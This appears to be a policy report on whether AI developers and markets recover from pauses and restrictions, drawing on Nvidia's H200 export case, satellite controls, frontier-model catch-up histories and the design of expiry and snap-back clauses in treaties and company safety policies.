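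The H200 was a better product, but Washington attached conditions to its sale in China, which are listed in Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Sales to China couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers or reduce the production capacity available to them. An outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips, and they faced a 25% tariff when they entered the country on their way to China. During a shortage, the capacity condition put Chinese buyers behind American ones even before Beijing made its own decision.

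Beijing then limited imports itself. It wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors, especially for inference, but allowed some H200s for training. In August, it approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence was understood to cover up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China. By November, several Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, and about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong awaiting import approval, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

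Many Chinese customers wanted to return to Nvidia. By the end of October, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Some buyers used intermediaries. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card that the US rules allowed, worth more than $35 billion at list prices. So the main obstacle was the Chinese government, which had its own reasons to refuse a product that Washington could cut off again.

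Chinese suppliers meanwhile gained customers and experience. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI accelerators to China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and had 34% of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026). Huawei shipped 572,000 and had 28%. Nine of the eleven Chinese chipmakers that IDC tracks increased their shipments. These figures count chips, so they overstate Huawei's position if its chips do less work than Nvidia's. Nvidia's total is surprisingly high for a company that expected no data-center computing revenue from China. No licensed H200s had arrived by then, so IDC may be counting weaker cards or chips that came through intermediaries.

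Companies that adapt their software to Chinese chips will be harder for Nvidia to win back. They have to rewrite and test programs built for Nvidia's tools, and switching back would mean repeating some of that work. Beijing's preference for Chinese chips in inference therefore matters even if Nvidia remains the first choice for training.

Nvidia hasn't explained why it stopped shipping the H200 to China in November. Kress, by then interim chief executive, told CNBC that Nvidia no longer ships the chip anywhere, according to Minval Politika's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200*, so the product's age may be part of the reason. Deliveries began eight months after the permission and ended three months later, so a permission tied to one product can stop being commercially useful long before anyone revokes it.

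On November 16, Washington also barred advanced US chips from foreign data centers that serve Chinese customers remotely. The investment bank Jefferies thought the rule might cut Nvidia's data-center revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Kress expected no effect on total revenue because other customers were waiting, and she has good evidence for the short run. Nvidia's revenue in the October quarter was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026), and the $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China was about 2% of its data-center revenue. The loss would hurt more once supply catches up with demand and Nvidia needs additional customers.

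Beijing had promoted domestic chips since well before 2022, so Nvidia would probably have lost some of its 95% share even without the controls. But the controls made the case for self-sufficiency much stronger, and nobody can say how much of that share Nvidia would have kept without them. Removing an American restriction was not enough to bring back the market, because by then Beijing also had to agree.

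### American satellites after 1999

The United States had already had a similar argument about satellites. Two Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in 1995 and 1996, and US companies shared technical information with China during the investigations. Congress responded by placing commercial satellites on the list of controlled munitions. From March 1999, manufacturers needed an arms-export licence even to sell satellites or parts to allies. European competitors used this as a selling point. The Franco-Italian company Thales Alenia Space offered a satellite advertised as free of parts covered by the American rules, so China could launch it without US approval.

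Everyone agrees that American manufacturers lost market share, but not on how much of the loss the rules caused. The Aerospace Industries Association, which lobbies for the manufacturers, said the US share of satellite exports fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005. Other critics cited a fall from 83% before 1999 to about 50% afterwards. The first comparison starts four years before the rules changed, so part of the fall may have happened before the change. The telecommunications crash of the early 2000s also reduced orders, and European manufacturers were improving anyway. In a market of perhaps 20 large commercial satellites a year, each contract is worth about five percentage points, so a few contracts can change a country's share sharply.

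Congress gave the president permission to relax the rules in January 2013, and most commercial satellites left the munitions list in November 2014, more than 15 years after the restriction began. Sales to China remained banned, so the change gave no evidence of whether Chinese buyers would return. Allied customers could buy American satellites throughout, but they faced delays and paperwork. A supplier can reduce those much more easily than it can persuade a government to give up its own industry.

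### Do users of AI services come back?

Switching AI services is usually much easier than switching chips or satellites. A person can open another chatbot in a minute. A company whose software calls a model over the internet can often switch to another provider with a small code change, though it then has to check that its instructions to the model still work and may need a new security review. Switching is hardest for customers that have built the service into many of their own systems or signed long contracts.

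Records of what people do are more useful here than surveys of what they intend. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin used data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to models from many companies. He found that new models gained users quickly and that their usage settled within weeks. Some releases took users from competitors, while others mostly brought in new demand. Many applications used several models at the same time.

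A pause is easier to reverse when customers use several models. A company that already uses two services can move its work to one while the other is suspended, then move it back later without signing a new contract or training its staff. The developer still loses revenue during the pause, probably very quickly, but it may regain much of it quickly if its model is good enough when it returns.

*State of AI* (2025), a larger study of OpenRouter's records that the company published with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that most users left a given model within months, but some early groups stayed much longer. About 40% of the users who started with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 were still using it five months later. The study suggests that some users stop looking once a model first solves their particular problem. A developer that delays a release by three months may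 therefore lose the users who would have settled on its model, even if the model is just as good when it appears. The study also found that some people who had stopped using models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek later came back, apparently after trying alternatives.

OpenRouter's customers chose a service that makes switching easy, so they probably switch more than ordinary office workers or large companies do. The studies also cover people who were free to choose, not customers who lost access to a model. The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the summer of 2026 would be a better test if Anthropic published how many customers left and how many returned.

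Customers who can easily switch to a rival's model are also easy to win back. A bank that needs six months to test a rival's model and rebuild its software around it may leave only after a long interruption, but once it has switched, it has little reason to repeat that work to come back. In a short suspension, a developer may therefore lose mainly casual use that it can regain, while in a longer one it begins to lose the customers who are hardest to win back.

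Foreign customers have another reason not to return in full. Export controls can cut off their access to an American model without any decision by its developer, so a foreign company or government may keep using an alternative from its own country, or an open model it can run itself, even if the American service is better. It would then return to the American service but give the developer less business than before and no longer depend on it.

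## AI developers that fell behind the frontier

Staff and customers who left a developer are more likely to come back if it has the best model again. Several developers have tried to return to the frontier since 2022. Google has succeeded twice, and Anthropic, which deliberately gave up an early lead, topped a major ranking by 2024. Three start-ups stopped trying, and larger companies hired their founders.

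MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, is the easiest measure for comparing developers in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023. Developers ran the test themselves and didn't always use the same method, so a difference of a point or two means little.

### Anthropic's early Claude

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, after the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed.

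In February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic had feared starting an arms race. NDTV quotes him calling the delay "very commercially expensive" and saying that the company "probably ceded the lead on consumer AI". He thinks the delay gained the world a few months.

Anthropic could quickly end its delay in releasing Claude. If it decided to release Claude when ChatGPT appeared, it needed about three and a half months. But waiting for another company to go first meant losing the advantage of being first.

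Anthropic took another year to reach the frontier. Claude 2 scored 78.5% on MMLU in July 2023, eight points below GPT-4. Claude 3 Opus scored 86.8% in March 2024 and took first place that month on Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. By then Amazon had invested $4 billion in Anthropic and Google had committed up to $2 billion.

Anthropic therefore regained its technical position, and its remaining loss is in the consumer market. It is uncertain how much of that loss the delay caused. Nobody knows whether an earlier Claude would have attracted a sudden crowd of users, and Anthropic, which was much smaller than OpenAI, might have struggled to serve them. Amodei also has an interest in stressing the sacrifice, as he did with Mythos. The delay's benefit is uncertain too, because he says a couple of other companies could already see how powerful such models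 were.

### Google's two returns

Google also first fell behind partly because it was cautious. It announced LaMDA, a conversational model, in 2021 but kept it from the public, partly because it might give false or offensive answers. After ChatGPT appeared, Google rushed out a chatbot, Bard. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's best model in May 2023, PaLM 2, scored about 78% on MMLU.

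Google merged its two main AI laboratories, and Alphabet's capital spending rose from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $52.5 billion in 2024, though not all of this was for AI. In December 2023, Google claimed 90% on MMLU for Gemini Ultra, but it had let the model produce 32 answers to each question. With the method OpenAI had used for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

A later Gemini model topped Arena in August 2024, and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Google its first record on the Epoch Capabilities Index in March 2025. The recovery took 20 months as measured by Arena and 28 as measured by the index. In June 2025 Google charged $1.25 per million input tokens (pieces of text) for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while OpenAI charged $10 for o3, according to Buntz (2025), in *New Gemini 2.5 Pro model achieves top-tier science and coding performance*.

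Google was still ahead early in 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and its closest rival, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 53 (The Decoder, *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). By June, Claude Fable 5 led a revised version of the index with 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In August, the forecasting company FutureSearch put Google's best models about 15 points behind the leaders and outside the top 15.

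*Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes Google's trouble with its next flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google had promised the model for June but reportedly discarded several candidates because they improved too little on Flash, its range of smaller models. Since the start of the year, it had been moving researchers and computing into coding, and by April its co-founder Sergey Brin was directly involved in a special coding team. Google also kept improving Flash, which needs less computing to modify, so several teams could try different approaches at once.

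On September 30, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. The model scored 53, level with GPT-6 Astra and 12 points above Google's best Flash model, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). It was five points behind Claude Opus 5.5. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with 59, one point ahead of Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Google had been out of first place for at most eight months.

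Google didn't stay at the frontier for long. Carbon went first to organisations that defend against cyberattacks, then to other customers on November 10. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). By November 18, Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third with a score of 61, behind Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

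### Meta, xAI and Mistral

Meta fell behind with Llama 4 in April 2025. Its previous large model, Llama 3.1, had roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o on MMLU. A specially tuned version of Llama 4 reached second place on Arena, but the downloadable version came 32nd. Meta then paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. Meta's capital spending in 2025 was about $72 billion.

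The group released its first model, Muse Spark, a year after Llama 4. By early September 2026, the later Muse Spark 1.3 had passed all of Google's models on the Artificial Analysis index. How close Meta is to the frontier now depends on the measure. Its Muse Wonder model was nine points behind Carbon on that index in October. In late November, Muse Wonder was fourth on Arena with 1,511 points to Carbon's 1,527, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. A gap that size means voters would prefer Carbon's answer only about 52% of the time.

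xAI started behind the frontier when Elon Musk founded it in 2023. Its first model, Grok-1, scored 73% on MMLU that November, 13 points below GPT-4. xAI raised $12 billion in 2024 and installed 100,000 Nvidia chips in Memphis in about four months. Grok 3 ranked first on Arena in February 2025, but xAI hasn't kept that position. In October 2026, Grok 4.7 scored 55.0% on the Vals Index, which tests models on professional work, while Muse Spark 1.3 scored 58.2% and Gemini 4 Argon led with 68.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race as Gemini 4 Argon leads*.

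The French company Mistral came close to the frontier early on, then fell behind. Former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded it in 2023, and in February 2024 its Mistral Large model scored 81.2% on MMLU. By September 2025 it had raised about €2.8 billion. Its main series has since reached Large 4, but no Mistral model was in Arena's top ten in late November 2026. That ranking alone is weak evidence, since OpenAI had no model in the top ten either, but Mistral has also never led a major general ranking. It has stayed in business partly by selling to European companies and governments that want a local supplier, which shows that a developer can fall behind the frontier and still survive.

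### Three that stopped

Inflection, a start-up that offered a chatbot called Pi, was close to the frontier when it stopped competing there. In March 2024, it announced a model that scored 85.5% on MMLU, about a point below GPT-4. Less than two weeks later, Microsoft hired two of Inflection's founders and most of its staff, and reportedly paid about $650 million, mainly to license its technology. Inflection had raised $1.5 billion, but Pi was free and had only a few million monthly users.

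Adept was building AI that operates ordinary office software. It had raised $415 million by June 2024, when Amazon hired its chief executive and part of his team. Adept said that continuing to build its own large models would have meant devoting much of its attention to raising money.

Two Google researchers founded Character.AI in 2021 after Google declined to release a chatbot they had built. It attracted about 20 million monthly users but had raised only $193 million. In August 2024, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and rehire the founders. One of them, Noam Shazeer, became a leader of the Gemini project, so Character.AI's failure contributed to Google's recovery. Character.AI kept its product and began to rely more on other developers' models.

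| Developer | When it was behind | Gap at the time | Money | How far it returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From March 2023 | 8 points on MMLU (Claude 2) | $1.5 billion raised by mid-2023; up to $6 billion more from Amazon and Google | First on Arena in March 2024 |
| Google, first time | From November 2022 | 8 points on MMLU (PaLM 2) | Alphabet's capital spending of $52.5 billion in 2024 | First on Arena in August 2024 and on the Epoch index in March 2025 |
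| Google, second time | From spring 2026 | About 15 points on the Artificial Analysis index | Alphabet's capital spending of about $91 billion in 2025 | First in October 2026, third in November |
| Meta | From April 2025 | 32nd place on Arena | $14.3 billion for Scale AI; $72 billion of capital spending in 2025 | Fourth on Arena in November 2026 |
| xAI | From its start in 2023 | 13 points on MMLU | $12 billion raised in 2024 | First on Arena in February 2025; later behind again |
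| Mistral | From February 2024 | 5 points on MMLU | €2.8 billion raised by September 2025 | Has not led |
| Inflection | March 2024 | 1 point on MMLU | $1.5 billion raised | Stopped |
| Adept | June 2024 | No comparable score | $415 million raised | Stopped |
| Character.AI | August 2024 | No comparable score | $193 million raised | Stopped |

The size of the gap did not predict which developers would recover. Inflection stopped when it was one point behind GPT-4, while xAI went from 13 points behind to leading a ranking 15 months later.

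### Money, chips, users and published methods

Money best distinguishes the developers that returned to the leading group from those that didn't. Google, Meta, xAI and Anthropic returned, and each had more money than any of the four that didn't. If money were irrelevant, there would be a 1 in 70 chance that the four that returned were also the four richest. Inflection's entire funding would have covered less than 11 days of Alphabet's capital spending in 2024.

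But success may also attract funding. In mid-2023, Anthropic and Inflection had each raised about $1.5 billion. Amazon and Google then invested in Anthropic, which was selling its models to businesses, while Inflection had little revenue to show investors. A developer that pauses therefore has to keep investors convinced that it will return, which is much easier for one with a profitable parent company.

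Designing its own chips seems to help a developer less than having plenty of chips. Google trained Argon on its own processors, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, and probably saved money by doing so. But those processors didn't keep Google from falling behind twice, and in mid-2026 it still described its computing supply as constrained. Meta and xAI recovered mostly with Nvidia chips, and Anthropic rented its computing from cloud companies.

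An existing user base gives a company time to catch up. Google's Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users in late 2025, according to The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, and Google could also offer its models to billions of people through Search, so it could go months without a competitive flagship model. But Anthropic recovered without such an audience, and Character.AI gave up even though it had a large one.

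Published research may explain how a newcomer could reach the frontier. Every model discussed here builds on the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. But published research can't explain why some developers recovered and others didn't, because all of them could read it. Leading developers now share less. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, because it didn't want to speed up progress. If others do the same, a newcomer will have to rediscover the methods or hire people who know them.

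### Were the leaders standing still?

Some of these recoveries may owe as much to the leaders' slow progress as to the followers' own work. Claude 3 Opus reached the frontier with an MMLU score barely above the one GPT-4 had achieved a year earlier. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 during that year but hadn't released a successor, so Anthropic had less catching up to do.

Google's second return coincided with restraint by both of its main rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic had paused some training over the summer, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra two days before Google announced Argon. Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point and GPT-6 Astra by two, so a slightly better model from either company could have kept Google out of first place. Google did drop to third when both released new flagships in November. But its rivals' restraint can't explain Argon's 12-point improvement over Google's own best Flash model,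 so Google would probably have rejoined the leading group anyway, though perhaps not in first place.

The tests can also penalise restraint. On GDPx, a set of 206 difficult professional tasks from SemiAnalysis, Opus 5.5 scored 12%, Carbon 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. Without the tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment, Astra moved to first and two more rival models passed Carbon, according to Playtech's *Google dă lovitura cu Gemini 4 Carbon*. This is partly because some models refuse risky requests in these fields. A developer can therefore appear to have fallen behind when it has only made its model more cautious.

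Rankings also change for technical reasons. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Google má opět nejlepší AI na světě*, Artificial Analysis changed its method the day before Google released Carbon, and the new version favours expensive American models. The same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 57 in February and 30 on the version in use in September. Other judges were less impressed by Google's return. thezvi called Argon a substantial advance but wasn't tempted to use it over the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, consider Neon an impressive improvement but "still overrated".

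### Is recovery getting harder?

Google's second return to the frontier took no more than eight months, compared with 28 for its first. The frontier was moving faster by then, but the second return was also shorter when measured in doublings of the frontier's time horizon, taking about two compared with four. But Google started from a better position the second time, because it had led only a few months before and no longer had to reorganise its laboratories.

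Nine episodes are too few to estimate the next developer's chance of returning to the frontier. Developers that return are also easier to notice than those that disappear. Aleph Alpha, a German company that once hoped to compete with OpenAI, turned away from building large general models in 2024, and other developers have surely done the same. A complete list would probably have a lower success rate than four in eight.

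Most of these developers also fell behind because of mistakes or lack of money rather than deliberate restraint, and it's unclear which way this biases the evidence. Meta had to work out what was wrong with Llama 4, while a developer that pauses a successful programme already knows how to continue. But Meta's researchers kept training models throughout. After a long halt, a developer's staff may be less practised, and some may have left rather than wait.

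Recovery is getting harder if followers' lags keep growing even when they spend as much as the leader. A follower's lag can be measured as the time between the leader first reaching a certain score and the follower reaching it on the same version of the same test. Lags might grow if leaders use their best internal models to speed up research and stop publishing their methods. If another start-up went from nothing to the frontier in under two years, as xAI did, that would be good evidence that latecomers can still reach it.

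Google's experience gives some reason to doubt that automated research will keep followers from catching up. Google was behind the frontier when, by its account, AI agents helped refine Gemini 3.8 Flash by repeatedly testing and improving it. A follower can use its own models this way, though a leader with better models may gain more.

Anthropic had the highest-scoring model on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, while it was delaying the pretraining of its next one. If it loses the lead in 2027 while its rivals continue at full speed, the time it takes to regain it would be much better evidence about deliberate restraint than any of these cases.

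## Rules for ending or reimposing a restriction

A developer that a government has stopped needs permission before it can try to return to the frontier. Whether it gets permission can depend on whether the restriction expires or continues if nobody acts. Suppose Congress bans large training runs. In the US Senate, 41 of the 100 members can usually block a bill by refusing to end debate, so 41 opponents could end a ban that expires after two years by blocking its renewal, while 41 supporters could keep a ban with no end date by blocking its repeal.

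There are at least five ways to arrange the end of a restriction, and each gives the power to block to different people.

| Rule | What happens if nobody acts | Who can block what |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The restriction ends | Anyone who can stop a renewal can end the restriction |
| Review date | The restriction continues | Anyone who can stop a change can keep the restriction |
| Repeal by vote | The restriction continues | Anyone who can stop the repeal can keep the restriction |
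| Right of withdrawal | The restriction continues for every party | Nobody can stop a party from leaving, though the others may punish it |
| Snap-back clause | The current position continues until a party complains, and then the earlier one returns | Only a group large enough to pass a new decision can stop the return |

A review date requires people to meet but doesn't require them to decide anything. If they disagree, the restriction stays as it was.

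*Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith, 2015) argues that the rules for ending a measure also affect whether anyone agrees to it. The UN Security Council needs nine of its 15 votes to pass a resolution, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. Undoing a resolution is just as hard, so members hesitate to pass one they may regret. A clause that lets someone end the resolution without a new vote makes it safer to support. Galbraith describes such a clause by who can activate it, what they have to show, and how long it takes to work.

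### How the Iran snap-back works

The best-known example is in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. Western negotiators worried that if Iran broke the agreement, they might not have the votes to bring the sanctions back. The Council therefore included a snap-back clause in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, which put the agreement into effect. It has three steps:

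1. A country that takes part in the agreement notifies the Council of what it believes is a significant failure to keep the commitments.
2. The Council votes within 30 days on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member has proposed such a resolution after 10 days, the Council's president must.
3. If the Council hasn't adopted the resolution when the 30 days end, the old sanctions apply again.

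A veto can't stop the sanctions from returning because it can only defeat a resolution, and the resolution put to a vote would keep the sanctions off. Russia and China would need nine votes and no veto from the other permanent members to pass it. As the Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran* explains, a permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could propose the resolution and then veto it.

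The agreement's own dispute procedure should also come before the complaint. Galbraith calculates that the dispute procedure and the complaint together take at least 65 days in practice. The country that complained can halt the process if the problem is solved. Even a completed snap-back doesn't undo everything, because the returning sanctions don't apply retroactively to contracts that companies lawfully signed with Iran while they were lifted.

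### August and September 2025

The United States tried to use the clause to reimpose UN sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after President Trump left the nuclear agreement. The remaining participants argued that a country that had left could no longer file a complaint, and the UN Secretary-General declined to proceed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program and UN Sanctions Reimposition* (2026). The attempt had no effect because other governments didn't accept that the United States was entitled to use the clause. The Biden administration dropped the claim in 2021.

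France, Germany and Britain, which had stayed in the agreement, complained on August 28, 2025. By then Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium was nearly 50 times the permitted amount, according to the United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025). On September 19, the Council rejected a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. A week later, Russia and China proposed extending the deadline by six months, but the United Nations recorded four votes in favor and nine against. The sanctions returned on September 27.

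The whole resolution, including the snap-back clause, was due to expire on October 18. Because the process took 30 days, the three countries had to complain by about September 18 or permanently lose the power to reimpose sanctions. An expiry date on a snap-back clause therefore gives its holders a reason to use it early, even if they would rather keep negotiating. Because the three countries used it, sanctions that would have ended permanently in October now have no end date, and lifting them would take a new resolution that any permanent member could veto.

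Russia and China rejected the result, arguing that the Europeans had broken their own commitments and hadn't completed the dispute procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and followed the resolution exactly. Russia's deputy ambassador said "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback" (RFE/RL, 2025). Russia, China and Iran also maintain that Resolution 2231 expired on schedule in October. UN officials disagree and have restored the old sanctions list and the website of the committee that oversees it, according to the United Nations.

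The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) reports that that committee still had no chair in September 2026. The Secretary-General had proposed members for a panel of experts to investigate violations, but the Council never approved them. On September 17, Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 members voted for it, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). Their vetoes could block the means of monitoring the sanctions even though they couldn't block the sanctions' return. A year earlier, an analyst had told RFE/RL that he would judge the snap-back by whether Western governments recreated this panel. By that test, the snap-back has failed so far. France is considering a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one that several governments set up for North Korea after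 a Russian veto in 2024.

Inspectors have been unable to check Iran's uranium stockpile since Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, so nobody outside Iran can say with confidence what has become of it. The last known stockpile included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60%, although the nuclear agreement allowed no more than 3.67%. The snap-back of sanctions came after inspectors lost access and did not restore it. Iran had declared in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop keeping its side of the agreement.

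The clause restored the legal restrictions on Iran, but not the smaller stockpile and the inspections of 2016, or the major powers' agreement that the restrictions were valid.

An AI agreement could use a snap-back clause to lift restrictions instead of reimposing them, allowing every party to resume training if one of them cheats. The clause would remove the legal obstacle on a known date, but the cheater would keep whatever progress it had made, and the parties might still argue about whether anyone had cheated. The procedure would also have to be shorter than the lead it is meant to protect. A 65-day procedure is slightly longer than the 1.9 months that the leading company in September 2026 could have paused before its closest rival caught up. The delay would be much less of a problem between countries if the leading country really had a one-year lead.

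### Do temporary restrictions end?

People who oppose a pause often fear that it will outlast its purpose, and a past pause in virus research gives them some support. In January 2012, leading flu researchers agreed to a 60-day pause on experiments that might make the H5N1 bird flu virus more contagious in mammals, but the pause lasted a year.

The US government imposed a broader pause in October 2014. It stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked researchers who already had money to stop voluntarily. The pause had no expiry date and was to last until the government adopted a policy for reviewing such work, so every delay in writing the policy prolonged it. The government's advisory board finished its recommendations in May 2016, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds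 most of this research, didn't lift the pause until December 2017, about 19 months after the recommendations and 38 months after the pause began.

The pause initially halted 21 projects, but NIH let 10 of them continue as exceptions. Researchers who wanted to resume the others needed approval under the new policy, and the first approvals of flu projects became public only in 2019. Permission to do the work remained insecure even after the pause ended. In May 2025, President Trump imposed a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research while officials wrote another policy.

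Germany made a temporary restriction on nuclear power permanent. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, the government ordered the country's seven oldest reactors to shut down for three months. An eighth was already offline. None of the eight restarted. That June, parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close them for good and the other nine by the end of 2022. The government later let the last three run until April 15, 2023, because of the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

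Germany's three-month nuclear shutdown is weaker evidence than it seems for the fear that temporary restrictions will last. The reactors stayed off because parliament made a new decision by a huge majority, not because nobody got round to ending the shutdown. An earlier government had already legislated for a nuclear exit in 2002. The temporary order may have made parliament's decision easier, since eight reactors were already off and there had been no blackouts.

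The later stages of Germany's nuclear exit are more relevant to AI. A simple majority in parliament could make nuclear power legal again, but that wouldn't restore the dismantled plants. Since 2017, German law has required operators to dismantle closed reactors without delay instead of sealing them and waiting. In October 2025, the energy company RWE demolished the two cooling towers at Gundremmingen, where the last reactor had closed less than four years earlier. In that year's election campaign, Friedrich Merz's conservatives had promised to examine whether a restart was still possible, given how far dismantling had gone. Their coalition agreement didn't include a restart, and the former operators didn't want one. Although parliament could still have legalized a restart, dismantling had removed most of that option. An AI restriction would have the same effect, whatever its expiry date,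 if it required companies to scrap their chips, but not if it let them stay ready to resume.

Biologists had a better experience with a moratorium on some recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new toxin genes or DNA from animal viruses. The letter also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide how to proceed. About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and ended the seven-month moratorium by agreeing that most of the work could go ahead under safety precautions matched to the risk.

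The guidelines that came out of the meeting still prohibited especially dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly pathogenic organisms (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025). NIH turned the meeting's conclusions into formal guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years. Local politicians could also reimpose a pause. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month pause on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, but took seven months to let them resume.

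The scientists who paused recombinant-DNA research wanted to do the work themselves and could decide among themselves when to resume it. Officials with little to lose from delay decided when gain-of-function research could resume. A voluntary pause among AI developers would resemble the DNA case and would probably end as soon as the developers wanted, which might be too soon. A government pause that lasts "until a safety policy is ready" would resemble the gain-of-function case. To avoid extending such a pause by accident, a legislature could set an expiry date that forced officials to finish the policy or seek a renewal, but the restriction might then end before anyone knew whether AI was safe.

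### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

Some AI companies have written rules for themselves that make a restriction depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for models with dangerous capabilities. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust those safeguards if another developer releases a system with similarly dangerous capabilities without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

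In Galbraith's terms, OpenAI activates this clause itself, decides whether it has met the standard, and faces no waiting period. No outsider can stop the company from using the clause. The public announcement is probably the strongest check, because the company can't do so secretly.

The clause makes restraint easier for OpenAI to accept, since the company doesn't have to promise to keep costly safeguards while a careless rival takes its customers. It also makes restraint easier to abandon. If several developers had the same clause, one with weak protection could give all the others grounds to lower theirs to just above its level. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but each company would judge its own contribution and could conclude that it was adding little to a danger someone else had created.

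The framework still constrained OpenAI to some extent in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reports that OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. The company won't necessarily seek an exception every time a clause allows one.

### Anthropic's abandoned pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than it could safely handle. Later versions let it lower its own requirements if a rival crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the pledge to pause. According to the new policy, if one developer paused while others continued without strong protection, the result could be "a world that is less safe". If Anthropic lacks a significant lead over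 its competitors, it no longer commits to pausing.

Anthropic's argument resembles the one behind OpenAI's clause, but OpenAI can relax its safeguards only after showing that a particular rival has released a dangerous system. Anthropic gave up its promise in advance because of what rivals might do. This makes Anthropic's restraint easier to abandon, since continuing to train no longer breaks a commitment.

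A company that hasn't promised to stop for as long as necessary may be more willing to stop for a while. Consistent with this, Anthropic later postponed pretraining in November 2026, though no pledge required it to, and it had held back Claude in 2022, before it had a policy at all. But a company's own pledge guarantees little. Anthropic wrote its promise and could remove it without anyone else's consent, and it did so in the year when such a promise was starting to matter.

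### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft treaty would be very hard to leave, unlike a company pledge. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, somewhat fewer than several 2025 models used, and restrict research into better methods.

The treaty would have no expiry date. An Executive Council, at first consisting of the United States and China, could amend it only by consensus, so either country could keep the restrictions in force. All parties would meet every three years to review the treaty, but these reviews may change little. The paper notes that the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty hold reviews every five years and have never amended that treaty. A technical body could adjust details such as the training limits more easily,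 subject to a veto by the Council.

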